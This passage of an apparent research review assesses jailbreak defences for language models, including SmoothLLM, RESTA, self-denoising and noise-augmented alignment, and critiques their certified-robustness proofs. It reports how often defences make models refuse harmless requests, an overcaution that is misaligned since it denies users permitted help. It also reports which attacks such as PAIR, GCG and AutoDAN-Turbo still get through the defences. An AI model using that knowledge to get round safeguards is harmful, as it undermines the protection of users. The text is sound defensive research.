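Arithmetic word problems suffered most, probably because numbers have no redundancy. A reader can still recognise "elephxnt", but changing a 3 to an 8 creates a different problem that looks equally valid. If a problem contains five digits and SmoothLLM changes 10% of the characters, at least one digit changes in about 41% of copies.

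The law results need some caution because each of the three models scored the same with and without noise, to three decimal places, on about 1,300 questions. Random changes to the characters should have altered at least a few answers, even if they did no harm on average. Perhaps the set-up did not apply the noise to these questions in the usual way.

The relative losses on IFEval were 8–13%, far below the 49% that Hase and colleagues measured for SmoothLLM on Vicuna. The newer models may be less affected by misspelt prompts, or the two teams may have used different settings or scoring.

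RESTA would probably lose less accuracy on arithmetic than SmoothLLM when the model explains its reasoning, because the model would do most of the calculation after returning to the clean prompt. Code may be more vulnerable, since the first 20 tokens often contain a function's name and inputs. If the vote gets either wrong, the program may fail its tests even if the rest of the code is correct.

### Refusing harmless requests

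A defence can also reduce quality by making a model refuse harmless requests. Zhang and colleagues measured this on six open models, using harmless prompts from ordinary users and from XSTest, a set that deliberately includes sensitive-sounding words. GPT-4o-mini classified the responses.

With SmoothLLM, the average rate of full refusal rose from 2.1% to 3.4% on ordinary requests and from 4.5% to 8.9% on XSTest. Llama-3.1-8B's rate hardly changed, but Gemma-2-9B's rate on XSTest rose from 6.4% to 15.2%. Changing characters may hide the context that shows that a sensitive word is harmless.

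XSTest also includes plainly worded harmful requests. The six models answered an average of 18.5% of these without a defence and 16.9% with SmoothLLM. So on requests without a jailbreak, SmoothLLM increased refusals of harmless prompts more than refusals of harmful ones.

The perplexity filter led to full refusals of 43–45% of ordinary requests, even though it barely affected accuracy on the benchmarks. But in Hase and colleagues' tests, such a filter rejected fewer than 1% of harmless prompts. The share of harmless requests a filter blocks evidently depends heavily on its threshold and on how users write.

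No one appears to have measured how often RESTA leads models to refuse harmless prompts, and embedding noise may behave differently from character noise. Dubey and colleagues found that embedding noise can weaken refusals, and Lin and colleagues' preliminary search found no noise that made a model refuse a harmless prompt. These results suggest that wrong refusals may be less of a problem for RESTA than for SmoothLLM, but confirming this would require a test on XSTest.

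## Can the loss of quality be reduced?

RESTA already limits the loss of quality by smoothing only the opening of an answer and by using directional noise. Other researchers have tried repairing each disturbed prompt before the model answers it, fitting the disturbance to the prompt, or training the model on disturbed prompts. These methods helped in several tests, but each test either disturbed the text or measured something other than smoothed output.

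### Letting the model fill in the gaps

The idea of repairing the input comes from image classification. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) describes the basic form, in which a denoiser D, a network trained to remove noise, comes before the classifier f. The smoothed classifier returns

g(x) = the class c for which P(f(D(x + ε)) = c) is largest.

The classifier itself needs no retraining. The Gaussian certificate still applies because it holds for any base classifier, including D followed by f.

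*Certified Robustness for Large Language Models with Self-Denoising* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses the language model as its own denoiser. The method hides random words in each copy of a text, has the model fill the gaps and classify the completed text, and takes a majority vote across the copies. If most of the words are hidden, the method deletes the gaps instead of filling them, because the model would have too little text to guess from.

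The test used Alpaca, an early instruction-following model, with 5% of the words hidden. On film reviews, accuracy was 89% without smoothing, 84% with the gaps left in and 90% with the gaps filled. On news topics, the figures were 85%, 82% and 84%. With 200 test examples, each score has a standard error of two to three percentage points, so filling the gaps may have recovered all of the loss or only part of it.

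The method also increased certified accuracy by 11.5% on reviews and 26.3% on news when an attacker could change 5% of the words. However, these gains did not come from filling gaps. *Advancing the Robustness of Large Language Models through Self-Denoised Smoothing* (Ji, Hou and colleagues, 2024) lists settings that hid 70–80% of the words in those tests, and at that level the method deletes the gaps instead of filling them.

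Ji and colleagues extended the method to jailbreaks on Vicuna-13B, using ten copies and 50 harmful requests. They counted a defence as successful only if the model recognised the request as harmful, not if it said it couldn't understand the question. With 30% of the characters changed, SmoothLLM produced confused replies of this kind to 76% of GCG prompts. Hiding 30% of the words instead produced them for 14%, and filling the gaps reduced this to zero. A judge that checks only for harmful content would have counted the confused replies as successes.

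They did not measure the quality of ordinary open-ended answers. The repair also takes a lot of extra computation, because the model has to write out every copy of the prompt again. For a 500-token prompt and ten copies, the model generates about 5,000 extra tokens, ten times the length of a 500-token answer.

### Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing

Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, combine random damage with rewording:

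1. Make several copies of the prompt and randomly change a fixed percentage of the characters or words in each.
2. Repair each copy with one of seven operations: correcting spelling, changing verb tenses, substituting synonyms, translating, summarising, paraphrasing or reformatting.
3. Answer each repaired copy and have a judge decide whether the answer complies or refuses.
4. If more than half comply, answer the original prompt. Otherwise, return one of the refusals at random.

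The system can choose the repair at random or with a small network trained to block jailbreaks and keep ordinary answers useful. The table shows results for the trained network, in per cent. "Rewording only" is semantic smoothing, which skips the random damage.

| Model | IFEval, no defence | IFEval, SmoothLLM | IFEval, rewording only | IFEval, disrupt and rectify | PAIR success, no defence | PAIR success, disrupt and rectify |
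|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 38.1 | 19.8 | 35.4 | 36.7 | 98 | 20 |
| Llama-2-7B | 36.6 | 17.0 | 30.9 | 33.6 | 12 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 61.6 | 31.3 | 56.2 | 58.0 | 32 | 10 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 63.2 | 44.0 | 58.7 | 61.2 | 56 | 12 |

The method lowered instruction-following scores by 1.4 to 3.6 points, while SmoothLLM lowered them by 18 to 30. Rewording alone achieved most of this improvement. The trained network also mattered, since choosing repairs at random lowered scores by 7 to 9 points. Lin and colleagues do not say which prompts they used to train the network. If those prompts resembled the test prompts, the scores may be too favourable.

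The IFEval scores are also hard to reconcile with step 4. If the system answers the original prompt whenever it accepts a request, it can lose quality only by refusing harmless requests. To get the reported score with random repairs, it would have had to refuse about a fifth of the requests that Vicuna could have fulfilled. In one published example, the scored answer is a response to a repaired prompt, so the table may measure those answers. If so, a system that follows step 4 might do better on ordinary requests than the table suggests, but it would also answer any accepted attack in its original form.

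The defence was fairly effective when PAIR could adapt to it, with attacks succeeding 2–22% of the time across the four models. AutoDAN-Turbo, a newer attack that combines several jailbreak strategies, was harder to stop, succeeding 38% of the time on Vicuna and Qwen and 31% on GPT-3.5 Turbo.

Repair cannot restore a changed digit, because a spelling corrector cannot detect the error. Rewording can also add new content. In one of Lin and colleagues' examples, it turned a gibberish attack string into an instruction to update databases.

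One copy took 0.7 seconds, two took 1.6, and ten took 7.7. With two copies, GCG succeeded against Llama-2 at most 1% of the time, partly because a tie counts as a refusal.

The guarantee in the paper's title concerns only the vote. Suppose the model refuses one repaired copy with probability a. To ensure that N copies stop the attack with probability at least 1 − e, Lin and colleagues require

a ≥ 1/2 + √(ln(1/e) / 2N).

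For ten copies and a 95% success rate, the bound requires a to be at least 0.89. The paper calls this bound tight, but an exact calculation gives about 0.70. Neither figure helps with a new attack, because the operator doesn't know a.

### Fitting the disturbance to the prompt

Long texts can usually lose a larger share of their words than short ones before a classifier makes mistakes. Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptDel*, therefore delete more tokens from longer texts. For a text of n tokens, the basic version deletes each token with probability

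max(m, 1 − c/n),

where m is a minimum rate and c is roughly the number of tokens to keep. If m is 0.7 and c is 30, the method deletes 70% of a 100-token text and 90% of a 300-token text.

They tested the method on RoBERTa, a model that assigns texts to categories, using reviews, emails and news articles. Its average certified radius was more than 50% larger than that of methods with a fixed rate, and its ordinary accuracy was at most two percentage points lower. The certificate covers inserted and deleted tokens as well as replaced ones. Adjusting the rate adds almost no computation, but they used 1,000 copies for each prediction and 4,000 for each certificate.

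These results cover only classification. A review can still sound positive after losing most of its words, but a model can't follow a request for a 200-word summary without commas if most of the request is missing.

*CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) also mainly certifies classification. A language model first picks the most important words of a text. The software then replaces some of them with synonyms from a dictionary, groups the resulting versions by meaning, and takes a vote within the largest group. Generating 1,000 versions this way was about 6.8 times as fast as with self-denoising because the language model did not have to write the replacements. Vicuna's accuracy was 91.0% on film reviews and 84.3% on news, both slightly higher than with self-denoising.

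Wang and colleagues also certified GPT-3.5's answers to GSM8K arithmetic problems, with an average radius of 1.16 words. A certificate for one word covers any replacement, including a different number, even though changing a number should usually change the answer.

The problem may lie in the proof, which assumes that a word no longer affects a copy once it has been replaced. But a synonym depends on the word it replaces, so an attacker's word can still affect the result, and the reported radii may be too large. The certificate also covers only changes to the shortened text, and a change to the original text could alter which words the model keeps.

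### Training on disturbed prompts

Training a model on noisy embeddings does not necessarily make its ordinary answers worse. When Jain and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on four sets of instructions, adding noise raised its average AlpacaEval win rate from 57.7% to 72.8%. Scores on MMLU and three other question sets hardly changed, and the noise added no computation. Jain and colleagues caution, however, that the noise may have weakened a chat model's ability to avoid toxic answers.

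The models were tested on clean prompts, so the results don't show whether training with noise improves answers to noisy prompts. The training noise was also far weaker than the noise that stopped attacks on Vicuna.

Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to cope with missing tokens. Their method keeps the system prompt and chat template intact and hides a random share of the user's tokens by preventing later tokens from attending to them, which leaves the positions of the remaining tokens unchanged. A majority vote over many copies of the request then decides whether to treat it as safe or harmful.

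The model was trained on 80% of AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful instructions. A varying share of each prompt was hidden, and the model had to give the correct safety label or refusal from the rest.

The table shows MMLU accuracy and the number of changed tokens the method supposedly withstands. The last column gives the largest number the paper's own proof supports, even for a very long prompt and a unanimous vote.

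| Tokens kept | MMLU accuracy | Reported median radius | Largest radius the proof allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 68.3% | 1 | 0 |
| 70% | 67.9% | 8 | 0 |
| 50% | 65.8% | 15 | 0 |
| 30% | 56.1% | 21 | 1 |
| 10% | 34.2% | 28 | 6 |

Accuracy was only 2.5 points lower when 50% of tokens were kept than when 90% were. Below 50% it fell quickly, and with 10% kept it was within about nine points of guessing. Cheng and colleagues do not report how the model scored on the same incomplete prompts before training, so it is unclear how much the training helped.

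A second table in the paper lists "benign accuracy", which the paper also describes as an MMLU score, on a different scale. Benign accuracy is 96.5% for the undefended model, 94.1% with 70% of tokens kept, 86.5% with 50% and 68.2% with 30%. The two sets of figures do not differ by a constant factor, and the paper does not explain the discrepancy.

With 70% of tokens kept, the success rate of GCG fell from 84.2% to 1.2%. SmoothLLM reduced the rate to 3.5%, but its benign accuracy was only 74.3%. The attack tests used requests from JailbreakBench, some of which come from AdvBench, so the model may have seen some of them during training.

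### Why the certificate fails

Suppose an attacker replaces r of the user's N tokens, and each copy keeps k tokens. The probability that a copy contains none of the replaced tokens is

ρ = C(N − r, k) / C(N, k).

The attack cannot affect these copies. For the rest, a share of 1 − ρ, the proof has to assume the worst, that the attacker can change every vote. The leading answer's share p₁ could then fall by 1 − ρ, and the runner-up's share p₂ could rise by the same amount. The leader is certain to stay ahead only if

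p₁ − p₂ > 2(1 − ρ).

Cheng and colleagues derive this condition in their proof, but their theorem and certification procedure require only p₁ − p₂ > 1 − 2ρ, which is lower by 1. For a single replaced token, ρ is the share of tokens hidden. If 70% of tokens are kept, ρ is 0.3 and the correct condition requires a lead of more than 1.4, which is impossible because a lead cannot exceed 1. The replaced token appears in 70% of the copies, which is enough to change the result of the vote by itself.

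The theorem's condition also gives absurd results when the method hides most tokens. If the method keeps 10% of the tokens and one token is replaced, the condition requires only a lead above −0.8, so it could certify an answer that was losing the vote.

The correct condition requires ρ to exceed one half, so the method must hide more than half the tokens to certify even one replacement. If it keeps 30% of the tokens, it can certify one replacement when p₁ is above 0.8, with an MMLU accuracy of 56.1%. Cheng and colleagues recommend keeping 70%, which gives no certificate.

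The radii reported for that setting are larger than even the mistaken theorem allows. If all 100,000 copies agree, p₁ is at least 0.99993 at the confidence level used, and the theorem then allows at most seven replaced tokens. The reported median is eight in one table, and the reported average is about 14 to 15 in another.

The error invalidates the reported radii but not the measured attack rates or MMLU scores. Certification required 100,000 copies per prompt and, for the full set of tests, about 450 hours of processor time on Nvidia H100s. An ordinary request took 1.95 seconds with the defence and 0.85 seconds without it.

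### Could these remedies work with embedding noise?

No published study appears to have combined any of these remedies with embedding noise and probability averaging.

Training on noisy embeddings would be the simplest method to adapt. Ordinary training on single noisy copies of each example lowers the model's mean log-loss over such copies, which is an upper bound on the smoothed model's log-loss. An operator could also train on the averaged probabilities, but this would require several noisy copies of each example. Neither option would increase the computation needed to answer a request.

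An operator could also place a denoiser between the embedding table and the rest of the network. A small one would add little computation. *Denoising-Aware Inversion* (2026), a study of privacy attacks, reports that a trained denoiser improved the reconstruction of text from noisy sentence embeddings by about 14–19 percentage points. Training the denoiser together with the network that reconstructed the text added another 5–13 points, even though the denoiser then removed the noise less accurately. This suggests that a denoiser used for smoothing should be trained to improve next-token predictions rather than to recover the exact embeddings. However, the study used embeddings of whole sentences, so its results may not carry over to embeddings of individual tokens.

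A denoiser that worked too well would undo the defence. At σ = 0.04, replacing each noisy vector with its nearest token would recover any attack along with the request. The copies would then be nearly identical, so averaging them would achieve nothing. Image denoisers largely avoid this problem because the noise can drown out an attacker's small changes to the pixels, whereas a hostile token is as easy to recover as any other.

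A useful denoiser would have to restore natural text but not attack strings. That might work against GCG's gibberish, but the denoiser might also restore PAIR prompts, which already resemble natural text. Training the whole model on noise carries a similar risk, because it may improve the model's handling of noisy attacks along with noisy requests. Training the model to refuse harmful requests despite the disturbance, as Cheng and colleagues do, might reduce this risk.

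Fitting the noise to the prompt would take almost no extra work. Huang and colleagues point out that the standard Gaussian certificate already allows the noise level to depend on the size of the input. An operator could use weaker noise for short prompts, which have less redundancy, and the certificate would still hold for changes that don't alter the prompt's length. But weaker noise would also shrink the certified radius and might let more attacks through.
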